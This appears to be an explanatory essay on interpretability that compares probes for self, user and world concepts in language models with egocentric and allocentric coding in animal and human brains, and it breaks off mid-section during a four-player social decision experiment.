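# Reference frames in interpretability: do language models encode self, user and world in relative or absolute terms?

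## Probes, frames of reference and missed concepts

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside the model. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, involves looking for patterns in a model's internal numbers that go with a concept, such as a statement being true or a speaker being angry. Researchers collect texts, label the ones that contain the concept, and look for a pattern that matches the labels. To label anger, they have to identify who is angry, either by name (the Assistant, as developers call the character a chatbot plays) or by role (whoever is talking). If they label by name but the model encodes anger by role, the search can miss the concept even though it is there. Neuroscientists met a similar choice when they studied how animals keep track of places, and they describe it in terms of reference frames.

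### Activations, probes and steering

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to these numbers, drawing partly on the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for the word "bank" differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. A token's list after a given layer is called an *activation*. The three models compared in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) have 32 or 48 layers, and each activation contains several thousand numbers. A conversation of a thousand tokens therefore produces more than thirty thousand activations in these models, and a researcher has to choose which to read.

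An activation is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a *direction* is a line through that space. Position along the line may stand for a concept, for example with positive reviews towards one end and complaints towards the other. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025. It also lists exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line captures.

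A *linear probe* is a classifier that reads a label off an activation by a weighted sum. If h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation and w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, the score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

and the weights themselves pick out a direction. To find weights for "this review is positive", Sadeghi and Becker took 2,000 reviews from the website Yelp, half of them positive, ran each through the model and recorded the activation at the last token, at a layer a little under halfway up. The simplest recipe then subtracts the average activation of the negative reviews from the average of the positive ones. Other recipes also correct for how much reviews of the same kind differ among themselves, which usually separates the two groups better.

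Researchers test the probe on examples it was not trained on. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Other studies report accuracy instead. A concept may be readable at some layers but not others, so researchers often train a separate probe for each layer, as in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026).

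A good score means that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but it does not show that the rest of the model uses that information. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that researchers who treat probe accuracy as a measure of importance will conclude that a model relies on concepts that are merely readable from its activations. Researchers usually test for reliance by *steering*, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes.

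*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one direction per word. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that scored high on the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that scored high on "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). To test whether the directions affected these preferences, the researchers added them at the tokens that name an activity. Adding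 "blissful" raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, being "trusted with something important to someone" was rated about 1,100 points higher than formatting data into tables.

Many directions fail this check. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, removing from the activations a direction associated with a model giving way and changing its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, which beat chance in a properly constructed statistical test, had no effect, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Only removing one that scored 0.778 made the model change its answer less often, by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but they are a reason not to read much into a probe that only beats chance. A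 failed steering attempt is not decisive either. For truth and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best one for changing behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

### One ball, three descriptions

A *reference frame* has an origin, the point one measures from, and axes, the directions one measures along. Suppose a woman stands in a car park, four metres north of the gate, facing north. A car, treated here as a point, is four metres in front of her with its bonnet pointing west, and a ball lies two metres beyond the car. At least three descriptions of the ball's position are correct.

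| Description of the ball | Origin | Axes | What makes it wrong, if the ball stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six metres ahead of me" | the woman | her front and her right | she turns or walks |
| "Two metres to the right of the car" | the car | the car's front and right | the car turns or drives off |
| "Ten metres north of the gate" | the gate | the points of the compass | nothing that the woman or the car does |

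The woman's description is *egocentric*, meaning that its origin is the observer and its axes follow the direction she faces. The description from the gate is *allocentric*, meaning that it refers to the surroundings and is the same for every observer. Wolbers and Wiener (2014), in *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation*, distinguish the two by what happens when the observer moves. If she turns on the spot, the ball's egocentric direction changes but its distance does not. If she walks, both generally change. The allocentric description stays the same in either case. Its weakness, they add, is that surroundings rarely supply an obvious origin. In a car park, a gate and a compass can provide the origin and axes, but in an oval square such as St Peter's in Rome it is unclear what should fix the axes.

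Researchers classify the description that starts from the car in different ways. According to *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, most of the literature on spatial cognition would count it as allocentric, because it relates the ball to another object and not to the viewer's body. Linguists who follow Stephen Levinson call it "intrinsic" and distinguish it from both the "relative" frame of a viewer and the "absolute" frame of the compass. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show why speakers need the distinction in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*. In one of their scenes, the same ball is behind the car for the camera, to the left of it for a woman standing nearby, and to the right of it going by the direction the car faces. All three statements are true, and a listener cannot tell from the words "to the right of the car" which frame the speaker has in mind.

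It is tempting to say that the three descriptions of the ball in the car park carry the same information. They do so only with help. To get from the woman's description to the one from the gate, one needs to know where she stands and which way she faces:

position of the ball = position of the woman + (distance ahead, taken in the direction she faces)

That puts the ball 4 + 6 = 10 metres north of the gate. Had she faced south from the same spot, "six metres ahead of me" would have put the ball at 4 − 6 = −2, two metres outside the gate. Somebody who hears only her words over the telephone cannot tell where the ball is. Similarly, if the woman is told that the ball is "ten metres north of the gate", she cannot tell whether to walk forward or turn round until she knows her own position and heading. Converting the description from the car likewise requires the car's position and heading.

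*Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (Hauser, 2026) gives an example of each gap from animal behaviour. A desert ant heading home tracks its distance and bearing to the nest without representing itself. If an experimenter moves it, it walks to where the nest would have been. Fruit bats appear to have something more like a map. Researchers released some of them about 80 kilometres from their cave, inside a crater where they could see none of their landmarks. Bats released outside the crater headed home at once, but those inside flew about at random until they cleared the rim, where they could place themselves on their map and head home.

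Hauser argues more broadly that the distinction applies well beyond space. "In ten minutes" is measured from the present, so it goes out of date as time passes. "An hour after sunrise" stays accurate, but it helps only someone who knows the current time. He makes the same case for body posture and for what one individual knows about another's knowledge, though he concedes that the evidence outside space is thinner and, for animals' sense of time, contested. For interpreting language models, the structure of the distinction matters more than the evidence from animals. Whenever an origin can move, a description can either move with it or stay fixed, and converting between the two requires a further fact, such as the current time.

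(The phrase has an unrelated use in interpretability. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, apply it to the set of directions through which a model's remaining layers turn an activation into predicted words. That has nothing to do with whose point of view a concept takes.)

### Whose anger?

In a conversation the origin moves at every change of speaker. The words "I", "you" and "my" already work this way: they pick out a different person depending on who utters them. An emotion can have either kind of description. "The Assistant is angry" is an example of *absolute coding*, tied to a fixed identity. "The present speaker is angry" is *relative coding*, tied to a role that passes back and forth. (Anger here means anger as a feature of the text, whether or not anybody feels it.)

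| Who is angry | Whose turn | "The Assistant is angry" | "The present speaker is angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the user | the user's | no | yes |
| only the user | the Assistant's | no | no |
| only the Assistant | the user's | yes | no |
| only the Assistant | the Assistant's | yes | yes |

The two labels agree when the Assistant has the turn and are opposite when the user has it. As with the ball, we need only one more fact to convert a complete relative record (the present speaker is angry, the other speaker is calm) into an absolute one that identifies who is angry. Here, that fact is whose turn it is.

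If both parties are angry, or neither is, the labels agree on every turn. This causes problems in practice because moods in real conversations tend to match. For example, an excited user gets an enthusiastic reply. In most of Sofroniew and colleagues' early examples, the user's message and the expected answer had a similar emotional tone, so they could not tell from the readings whether a direction followed the user's state or the Assistant's coming reply. They had to write prompts in which the two differed. A probe with labels in the wrong frame will appear to work on data where moods match, but it fails on conversations where one party is furious and the other is calm, which are often the ones a researcher cares about.

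Now suppose that the conversations do separate the moods, and that a probe for "the Assistant is angry" scores close to 0.5. This result shows only that training the probe found no weighted sum of the activations at this token and layer that predicts the label on these texts. It does not show that the model fails to represent the Assistant's anger. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about a linear representation holds for one model, one place in that model, one definition of the concept and one set of data, and the same restriction applies to a claim that the representation is missing.

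A probe's results can depend a good deal on the layer, the token position and the surrounding prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes for whether a prompt belongs to a test or to real use. In five of six models, the probe worked best in the middle and later layers. The researchers read every probe at the last token, but in the sixth model this gave results near chance outside the first few layers, so they also averaged over all the tokens. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), two directions for one concept were almost identical when they came from different examples in the same surrounding prompt (a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but 68 degrees apart when the surrounding prompt changed.

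Some concepts remain hard to detect even with a more powerful probe. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can also detect patterns that no weighted sum captures, and the concepts that were hard for one were near chance for the other. This makes it less likely that the linear probes were too simple, but the researchers may still have probed for the wrong concept. People most easily overlook the concept's definition, because it is built into the labels and looks like a given. The standard example comes from a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes for black and white discs reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy and probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent.

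A test gives a *false negative* when it fails to detect a concept the model has. This is in one respect worse than a false positive, because researchers can steer with a spurious direction, see that nothing happens and drop it, but if they find no direction, they have nothing to steer with and usually stop searching. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would track a character's emotional state at every token, including those where the emotion has no bearing on the words, and found no convincing one. They were careful not to rule the state out, concluding that if Claude Sonnet 4.5 has such a state, it is probably represented non-linearly or left implicit in earlier tokens for the model to look up when needed.

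Before measuring anything, a researcher has to guess which frame to expect, and the model's task gives reasons to expect either. The model must predict the next word of whoever is talking, so a relative description of the current speaker, one that works for any speaker, would be useful. It also has to keep facts about named people straight over many turns, which is easier with an absolute description that stays attached to each person when the speaker changes. Brains face a similar mix of demands. Wolbers and Wiener describe a literature that assigns egocentric coding to some brain regions and allocentric coding to others, along with a growing number of results that don't fit this division.

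## Egocentric and allocentric coding of space in the brain

To find out which frame a neuron uses, researchers record from it while an animal moves around. A thin electrode beside the cell picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another, and the researchers measure how many it fires per second. They plot this firing rate against a variable, such as the direction the animal faces, to get a *tuning curve*. The researchers choose the variable, just as someone training a probe chooses the labels, and a neuron whose curve has a sharp peak for one variable can have a flat curve for another.

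The classic results concern allocentric variables. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported *place cells* in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. In an open arena, its firing depends little on which way the rat faces. A *head-direction cell* fires when the rat faces a particular direction, such as north-east, wherever it stands. Landmarks anchor this direction, rather than the Earth's magnetic field. Each *grid cell* fires at many places in the same arena, and these places form a repeating triangular pattern. In their history of this research, Moser, Moser and McNaughton thought that spatial mapping might be among the first cognitive functions to be understood in mechanistic detail.

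### The lateral entorhinal cortex

The hippocampus receives input from the rest of the cortex along two main routes, the medial and the lateral entorhinal cortex. Grid cells are in the medial part. Hargreaves, Rao, Lee and Knierim (2005) recorded from both parts in rats and asked how much a neuron's firing reveals about the rat's location in the room. The usual measure divides the floor into small squares and computes

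information per spike = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

where pᵢ is the share of its time that the rat spends in square i, rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate there, and r is its average rate overall. A neuron that fires only in one quarter of the floor, at four times its average rate, scores 0.25 × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A neuron that fires at the same rate everywhere scores zero.

By this standard, medial neurons carried a good deal of spatial information and lateral neurons carried little. This suggested that the medial route supplies the hippocampus with the "where" of an experience and the lateral route with the "what". Deshmukh and Knierim still described this as the field's view in 2011, although in their own experiment some lateral neurons fired near objects placed in the arena.

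The measure has a blind spot, however. Suppose that a neuron fires whenever the centre of the arena is to the rat's left. From almost any square, there is some heading that puts the centre on the left. If the rat faces every way equally often in every square, the neuron's average rate is the same in all of them and it scores zero, even though each spike carries information about where the centre is relative to the rat. To detect such a neuron, one has to plot its firing against the *egocentric bearing* of the item, which *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* computes as

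egocentric bearing = arctan2(y_item − y_animal, x_item − x_animal) − head direction

The arctan2 term is the direction from the animal to the item on a map, and the subtraction makes it relative to the animal's heading. With angles measured anticlockwise from east, an item due north of the rat is at 90° on the map. If the rat faces east (0°), the item's egocentric bearing is 90°, directly to the left. If the rat turns to face north, the bearing becomes 0°.

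In 2018, Wang, Chen and colleagues in Knierim's laboratory tested lateral entorhinal neurons in egocentric coordinates. They found tuning curves with clear peaks for the egocentric bearing of walls, the arena's centre, objects and goals. The Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute's *Lateral Entorhinal Cortex encodes an egocentric perspective of objects in the environment* describes the region as encoding experience from a first-person perspective, whereas place cells, grid cells and head-direction cells are world-centred. Researchers had previously tested the region in room coordinates and, for thirteen years, treated it as largely non-spatial. The choice of reference frame may not fully explain that earlier result, because spatial selectivity also varies from front to back within the lateral entorhinal cortex. Results therefore depend on where the electrodes are placed, much as a probe's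 score depends on the layer.

Recordings alone cannot show that the rat uses this information. Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge (2020), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations*, destroyed the lateral entorhinal cortex in some rats and tested their memory for which object belonged in which place. These rats did worse than healthy ones on both an egocentric and an allocentric version of the task. They scored at chance on the egocentric version and above chance on the allocentric one, which fits the recordings, but a score at chance and one slightly above it may not differ reliably from each other. The impairment on both versions also suggests that the region does more than supply egocentric bearings.

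Researchers also found egocentric neurons in the postrhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. LaChance and colleagues recorded from 338 neurons there while 11 rats foraged in a square arena 1.2 metres across. According to Neuroscience News' *Knowing where the center of a space is helps inform spatial awareness*, 39 per cent of the neurons encoded the egocentric bearing of the arena's centre and 17 per cent encoded its distance. Bearing, distance and the rat's heading are together enough to work out its position in the room, by the same arithmetic that located the ball in the car park.

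Some neurons are hard to classify as egocentric or allocentric. LaChance and Hasselmo (2024), in *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices*, placed two identical landmarks on opposite sides of an arena. Some postrhinal head-direction cells then fired in two opposite directions, as though they were responding to the view of a landmark rather than to direction within the arena. Head-direction cells in the entorhinal cortex stayed allocentric.

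### When an allocentric neuron looks egocentric

The formula for egocentric bearing contains only the positions of the rat and the item and the rat's heading. A neuron that responds to place or heading in purely allocentric terms can therefore appear to have egocentric tuning if the rat moves about unevenly. Take a head-direction cell that fires whenever the rat faces north, and a rat that prefers the southern half of its arena. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the rat face only north or south and stay on the line that runs through the centre in those directions. In a session of 100 minutes, its time might divide up like this:

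| Position of the rat | Facing north (the cell fires) | Facing south (the cell is silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Southern half | 40 minutes, centre ahead | 40 minutes, centre behind |
| Northern half | 10 minutes, centre behind | 10 minutes, centre ahead |

The centre is ahead of the rat for 50 minutes and behind it for the other 50. The cell fires for 40 minutes while the centre is ahead and for 10 while it is behind. The cell has no egocentric tuning, but on a plot of firing against egocentric bearing it looks four times as active when the centre is ahead, entirely because the rat prefers one half of the arena.

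One way researchers guard against this is to fit statistical models that predict the neuron's spikes from different combinations of position, heading, speed and egocentric bearing. They count the neuron as egocentric only if including the bearing improves the prediction. In the example above, heading alone predicts the spikes as well as heading and bearing together. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* used this kind of comparison on neurons that fire near the corners of an arena and found that most were allocentric.

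A second check is whether the tuning stays the same in different parts of the arena. The cell in the table would fail, because it fires with the centre ahead when the rat is in the south and behind when the rat is in the north. LaChance and colleagues' centre-bearing neurons kept their preferences across locations and over time.

Another useful control is to compute the bearing of an absent object. *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion* looked for neurons tuned to the egocentric bearing of a rat's home cage, which was placed inside an arena. The study repeated the calculation for sessions without the cage, using the middle of the arena instead. Tuning that appeared equally in both could not be a response to the home. Among 342 neurons, the study found no convincing home-bearing cell. One of the best candidates had a vector length of 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no preferred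 bearing and 1 means that every spike occurs at the same bearing.

These checks all use movements that the animal chose, and a more direct approach is to move part of the surroundings. In *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding*, researchers put four blue lights on one side of a maze and then rotated the whole set-up by 90 degrees. The preferred directions of the 28 head-direction cells they recorded rotated by a median of 62.9 degrees. Border cells in the retrosplenial cortex, which fire when a wall is in a particular direction from the rat, kept the same preferred direction relative to its body. The rotation should have disturbed this tuning if it were a by-product of heading.

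### The displacement test

In this kind of experiment, researchers move the origin or axes of one reference frame, keep the others fixed, and check whether the tuning curve moves too. In monkeys, they can move the eyes, head and body separately, which lets them distinguish between several egocentric frames.

Yang and Gu, in *Distinct spatial coordinate of visual and vestibular heading signals in macaque FEFsem* (2017), applied the test to neurons that respond to the direction in which a monkey is travelling. A monkey sat with its head and body fixed and looked at a spot straight ahead. The researchers moved it on a platform in one of eight directions, or kept it still and showed it a pattern of moving dots that simulated the same movement. The first condition stimulates the balance organs of the inner ear and the second stimulates only vision. They plotted each neuron's firing rate against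 the direction of travel, then had the monkey look 20 degrees to one side, or 20 degrees up or down, and plotted the curve again. Finally, they slid one curve along the axis until it matched the other as well as possible and computed

displacement index = shift of the tuning curve ÷ change in eye position

An index of 1 means the curve moved all the way with the eyes, so the neuron is eye-centred. An index of 0 means the curve did not move, and Yang and Gu call such a neuron head-centred.

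| Region | Signal | Neurons | Mean displacement index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal eye field (pursuit area) | visual | 171 | 0.74 |
| Frontal eye field (pursuit area) | balance | 71 | 0.14 |
| Medial superior temporal area (upper part) | visual | 99 | 0.95 |
| Medial superior temporal area (upper part) | balance | 54 | 0.17 |

Both regions thus represent the two signals in largely separate frames, and even a single neuron can do so. One frontal neuron had an index of 0.63 for visual motion and 0.04 for real motion. A neuron's reference frame therefore has to be specified separately for each signal. The averages also combine neurons with different frames. Of the frontal neurons with visual tuning, 46.8 per cent were eye-centred, 15.8 per cent were head-centred and 24.6 per cent were reliably in between. The rest were too noisy to classify.

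Yang and Gu point out a problem with some earlier versions of the test. If researchers measure only part of a tuning curve, such as its rising slope, they cannot tell whether a change in eye position has moved the curve sideways or made it taller, because both produce higher firing rates at the same directions. Measuring the full circle of directions distinguishes the two effects.

Another limitation is that the test can distinguish only between frames that the experimenter has moved relative to each other. Yang and Gu's monkeys could move their eyes but not their heads or bodies, so an index of 0 is equally compatible with a head-centred, a body-centred and a world-centred code. Earlier work on the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) had a milder form of the same problem. This area, in the parietal cortex towards the top and back of the brain, receives signals from vision, hearing, touch and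 the balance organs, which Zhejiang University describes it as combining into an "abstract self-space". Researchers had moved the monkeys' eyes and heads and found that the tuning to real motion stayed fixed relative to the body. But they had never turned the body relative to the room, so an egocentric, body-centred code and an allocentric, world-centred code would have given the same result.

Chen, DeAngelis and Angelaki turned monkeys' bodies to test whether neurons in parietal cortex code heading relative to the body or the world (*Flexible egocentric and allocentric representations of heading signals in parietal cortex*, 2018). When the monkeys' gaze stayed fixed relative to the body, the neurons' tuning curves moved with the body, as an egocentric code predicts. When the monkeys kept their eyes on a point fixed in the room, the curves moved only part of the way, so the code was intermediate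 between body-centred and world-centred. The first condition alone would have made these neurons look simply egocentric.

### Gain fields and basis functions

Intermediate results are puzzling if one expects every neuron to have a frame of its own. They make more sense if many neurons combine two variables and leave the conversion to later stages. Vision in monkeys provides the standard example. The position of an object on the retina is eye-centred, and to find where the object is relative to the head one has to add the position of the eyes:

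position relative to the head = position relative to the gaze + position of the eyes

Andersen and Mountcastle recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that respond to a light in one patch of the visual field, their *receptive field*. When a monkey shifted its gaze and the light moved with it, the receptive field kept its shape and place relative to the gaze, but the strength of the neuron's response changed, as *Eye position modulates retinotopic responses in early visual areas* recounts. This dependence on eye position is called a *gain field* because it acts like the volume control on an amplifier. In an example from *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, a neuron fires one more spike per second for every degree the eyes move to the right, even though the light falls on the same part of the retina.

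The firing rate of a single neuron of this kind is ambiguous, because it rises both when the light moves closer to the middle of the receptive field and when the eyes move to the right. A population of these neurons resolves the ambiguity. The smallest example that shows how this works has two positions of the light relative to gaze and two eye positions.

| | Object at the centre of gaze | Object 10° right of gaze |
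|---|---|---|
| **Eyes straight ahead** | 0° from the head's midline | 10° right of the head's midline |
| **Eyes 10° to the right** | 10° right of the head's midline | 20° right of the head's midline |

Suppose that a later neuron should respond only when the object is 10 degrees to the right of the head's midline. It must be active in the top-right and bottom-left cells of the table and silent in the other two. Some of its input neurons depend only on the object's position relative to the gaze, and the rest depend only on the position of the eyes. Any weighted sum of these inputs has the same total over both diagonals, because each diagonal contains each row and each column once. A neuron that responds to such a sum therefore cannot be active on one diagonal and silent on the other.

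If the inputs *multiply* the two variables, the problem disappears. In the simplest version, each cell of the table has its own neuron, which fires only for that combination. Adding the top-right and bottom-left neurons gives the head-centred response. Adding the two neurons in the right-hand column gives an eye-centred one, "10 degrees right of gaze", whatever the eyes are doing. The same four neurons support both readings, and only the weights differ. (A language model would need a similar product, or interaction term, for a linear probe to recover both relative and absolute labels.)

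Zipser and Andersen (1988) trained an artificial neural network to do the conversion. It received the position of an object on the retina and the position of the eyes, and had to produce the object's position relative to the head. Nobody designed its intermediate units to have gain fields, but training gave them gain fields similar to those of the parietal neurons. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) set out the general principle with *basis functions*, a set of simple functions whose weighted sums can approximate a very wide range of others, much as a sum of pure tones can approximate any sound. In their model, neuron i responds to gaze-relative position x and eye position e with

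rᵢ = fᵢ(x) × gᵢ(e)

where fᵢ is a bell-shaped curve and gᵢ an S-shaped one. A later stage can then compute an eye-centred response, a head-centred response or something in between as Σ wᵢrᵢ, simply by choosing the weights wᵢ. The cost is in numbers. Ten curves for each of two variables require a hundred neurons to cover every combination, and a third variable brings the total to a thousand.

On this account, a weighted sum can recover both frames, so it is a mistake to ask which one the population "really" uses. Eye-position gain fields are common enough for the idea to be plausible. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* lists reports of them from the first visual area of the cortex up to the parietal lobe and describes them as perhaps ubiquitous in visual areas. It is less certain that the brain relies on them for the conversion. According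 to *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping to Predictive Eye Position Updating*, recordings in one parietal area showed that gain fields did not reflect a new eye position until about 150 milliseconds after the eyes had moved. Any conversion during that interval would use the old eye position and misplace the object. However, another analysis extracted eye position from the same area before the movement, so the matter is unsettled.

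Rats have neurons that combine variables in a similar way. In *Interaction of egocentric and world-centered reference frames in the rat posterior parietal cortex*, Wilber, Clark and colleagues describe cells that respond to combinations of a landmark's egocentric bearing and the rat's heading on the map. Adding those two angles gives the landmark's direction on the map, so a population of such cells could serve the same purpose as gain fields. Hauser discusses an influential model of rat navigation in which one stage mixes the two frames, storing the distance to each object egocentrically and its bearing allocentrically.

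### One set of weights for two frames

Later stages that read from basis functions need different weights for each reference frame. Sasaki, Anzai and colleagues, in *Flexible coding of object motion in multiple reference frames by parietal cortex* (2020), found a population of neurons from which later stages could use the same weights for both frames. They trained two monkeys to report whether an object was drifting to the left or right of vertical while the monkeys themselves moved sideways. In some trials the monkeys had to judge the motion relative to the head and in others relative to the world, so the same motion on the retina could require opposite answers. The two kinds of trial came in random order, and the colour and shape of the spot the monkeys looked at indicated which frame to use.

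The monkeys were good at switching between the head and world tasks. For each direction of self-motion, the researchers determined which object direction the monkeys took to be vertical. The results for leftward and rightward self-motion should differ by 35.5 degrees if the monkeys ignored their own movement, as the head task requires, and by zero if they fully allowed for it, as the world task requires. In the head task, the difference was 10 to 15 per cent larger than predicted. In the world task, it was 9.4 degrees when moving dots only simulated self-motion and 0.75 degrees when the platform moved.

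The researchers recorded from 223 neurons in VIP and 177 in a part of the medial superior temporal area. The tuning curves in VIP shifted towards world coordinates during the world task, starting about a second into the trial, but those in the temporal area did not shift significantly. The researchers then trained a linear decoder, which works like a linear probe, to classify the object's motion as leftward or rightward in whichever frame the task called for. Using a single set of weights on VIP activity, the decoder did about as well as the monkeys in both tasks. The same method failed almost completely in the world task when applied to activity from the temporal area.

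The decoder pooled neurons recorded at different times, so its success shows what a population like this could support, not what the brain reads from it. Few if any of the neurons had to be world-centred for the decoder to succeed. Even during the world task, individual tuning curves varied widely in how well they lined up in world coordinates, and the shift was a matter of degree. But the decoder's weights were constant, so the change of frame must have come from the neurons' activity, which reflected information about the monkey's own movement when the task required it. Researchers could not have detected this change from recordings of the head task alone.

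## Self and other in the brain: coding by person or by role

The brain could encode social information, like spatial information, in different reference frames. Someone buying a present for a friend has to keep track of two people's tastes. The brain could store these by person ("what I like" and "what she likes") or by role ("the tastes that decide this purchase" and "the tastes that don't"). When people shop for themselves, the two schemes match because their own tastes decide the purchase. To tell the schemes apart, an experimenter has to change who holds which role, just as Yang and Gu varied monkeys' eye position to distinguish eye-centred neurons from head-centred ones.

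### Choosing on a partner's behalf

Earlier research had linked two neighbouring regions on the inner surface of the frontal lobe to self and other. Activity in the lower one, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, varies with how much a person values the options in front of them. The upper one, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, is active when people think about other people's intentions. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, asked whether the two regions divide by person or by role.

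They had people choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. People differ in their *discount rate*, which is how quickly a sum loses value for them as the delay grows. A common formula is

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k is the person's discount rate. Suppose that the choice is between £10 today and £20 in 50 days. For a patient person with k = 0.005 per day, the later sum is worth £16 and wins by £6. For an impatient person with k = 0.06, it is worth £5 and loses by £5. If the immediate sum rises to £14, the patient person's preference weakens to £2 and the impatient person's strengthens to £9. Brain activity that tracks the patient person's preferences should therefore fall from the first choice to the second, and activity that tracks the impatient person's should rise.

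Nicolle and colleagues screened 87 people, picked the ten most impatient (those with the highest discount rates) and the ten most patient (those with the lowest), and paired each patient person with an impatient one. Partners learned each other's preferences by guessing the other's choices and then seeing the answers. In the scanner, they chose for themselves in some blocks of 40 trials and on their partner's behalf in others, with real money at stake for both. The researchers excluded one person who had not learned the partner's preferences well enough, which left 19.

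The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers activity from changes in the blood supply. They looked for activity that went up and down with the gap in value between a person's preferred option and the other one. Both people's preferences showed up at once, but their locations depended on whose choice it was:

| Choosing for | Lower region tracks | Upper region tracks |
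|---|---|---|
| oneself | one's own values | the partner's values |
| the partner | the partner's values | one's own values |

Nicolle and colleagues use *executed* for the values behind the actual choice and *modelled* for the values of the person not being chosen for. They interpret the lower region as coding executed values and the upper region as coding modelled values, whoever holds them. The instruction at the start of the block sets these roles by telling people whom they are choosing for.

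To test this, they took five points from the bottom of the area to the top. At each point they measured how much more strongly activity tracked executed values than modelled ones, then fitted a straight line through each person's five results. If there were no gradient, the slopes would average about zero. The t statistic, which divides the average slope by its standard error, was 6.28. With 19 people, a value beyond about 2.1 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance. The same test for self versus other gave −1.06, which could easily arise by chance. The two gradients also differed reliably (t = 6.18), and part of the temporoparietal cortex, further back in the brain, showed the same pattern.

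Earlier tasks could not have revealed the swap because they almost always covered only the first row of the table. People made their own choices and only thought about other people's, so a region that encoded executed values looked like one that encoded the person's own values. A researcher who reads only the Assistant's turns would find it just as hard to tell the two labels for anger, by name and by role, apart.

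A later study supports the lower region's half of the swap better than the upper region's. Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019), in *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, ran a near repeat of the experiment with 20 people. The lower region again tracked the values of whoever the choice was for. Their own statistical model showed no signal in either region for the values of the person the choice was not for. When they used Nicolle and colleagues' model instead, that signal appeared in the upper region, but further back than in the original study. They also cite research on learning to benefit other people that found a gradient from self, lower down, to other, higher up. The evidence for modelled values therefore depends on the analysis, and the brain may still code by person in other tasks.

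It is also unclear what such a gradient would correspond to in a language model, because the gradient concerns location in the cortex, and neighboring numbers in an activation have no special relationship. Piva and colleagues also ran an analysis that is closer to a probe. They trained a classifier on the pattern of activity inside a small sphere in the upper region to distinguish choices where one option was much better from choices where the two were close. A classifier trained on people's own choices also performed above chance on choices they made for somebody else, and vice versa. The region therefore encodes the values behind the current choice in a way that is at least partly the same whether people choose for themselves or for somebody else.

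### Four players in random order

An experiment with only two people allows few ways to assign roles. Wittmann, Lin and colleagues (2025) used four people in *Basis functions for complex social decisions in dorsomedial frontal cortex*. Each of the 56 participants first did a simple visual task, judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. In the scanner, they then saw scores from 0 to 6 for themselves, a partner and two opponents, based on each player's actual performance. The order of the four players changed from trial to trial. Participants learned which comparison to make only after the last score. They had to compare themselves with one opponent, their partner with one opponent, or one team with the other. They could then "engage", which was the better choice if their side had scored higher, or "avoid".

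One way to do this is to attach each score to a person. Another is to attach it to a position in the sequence (first score, second score and so on) and work out later which person each position belongs to. Wittmann and colleagues describe the second method with three sets of weights, which they call basis functions by analogy with those in spatial coding. One of them, [1 1 −1 −1], adds the first two scores and subtracts the last two. Suppose the scores appear in the order partner 5, self 3, first opponent 4, second opponent 1.

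| Weights | What they compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [1 1 −1 −1] | first two players with last two | 5 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 3 |
| [1 −1 1 −1] | first and third with second and fourth | 5 − 3 + 4 − 1 = 5 |
| [1 −1 −1 1] | first and fourth with second and third | 5 − 3 − 4 + 1 = −1 |
| [1 1 1 1] | nothing (the total) | 5 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 13 |

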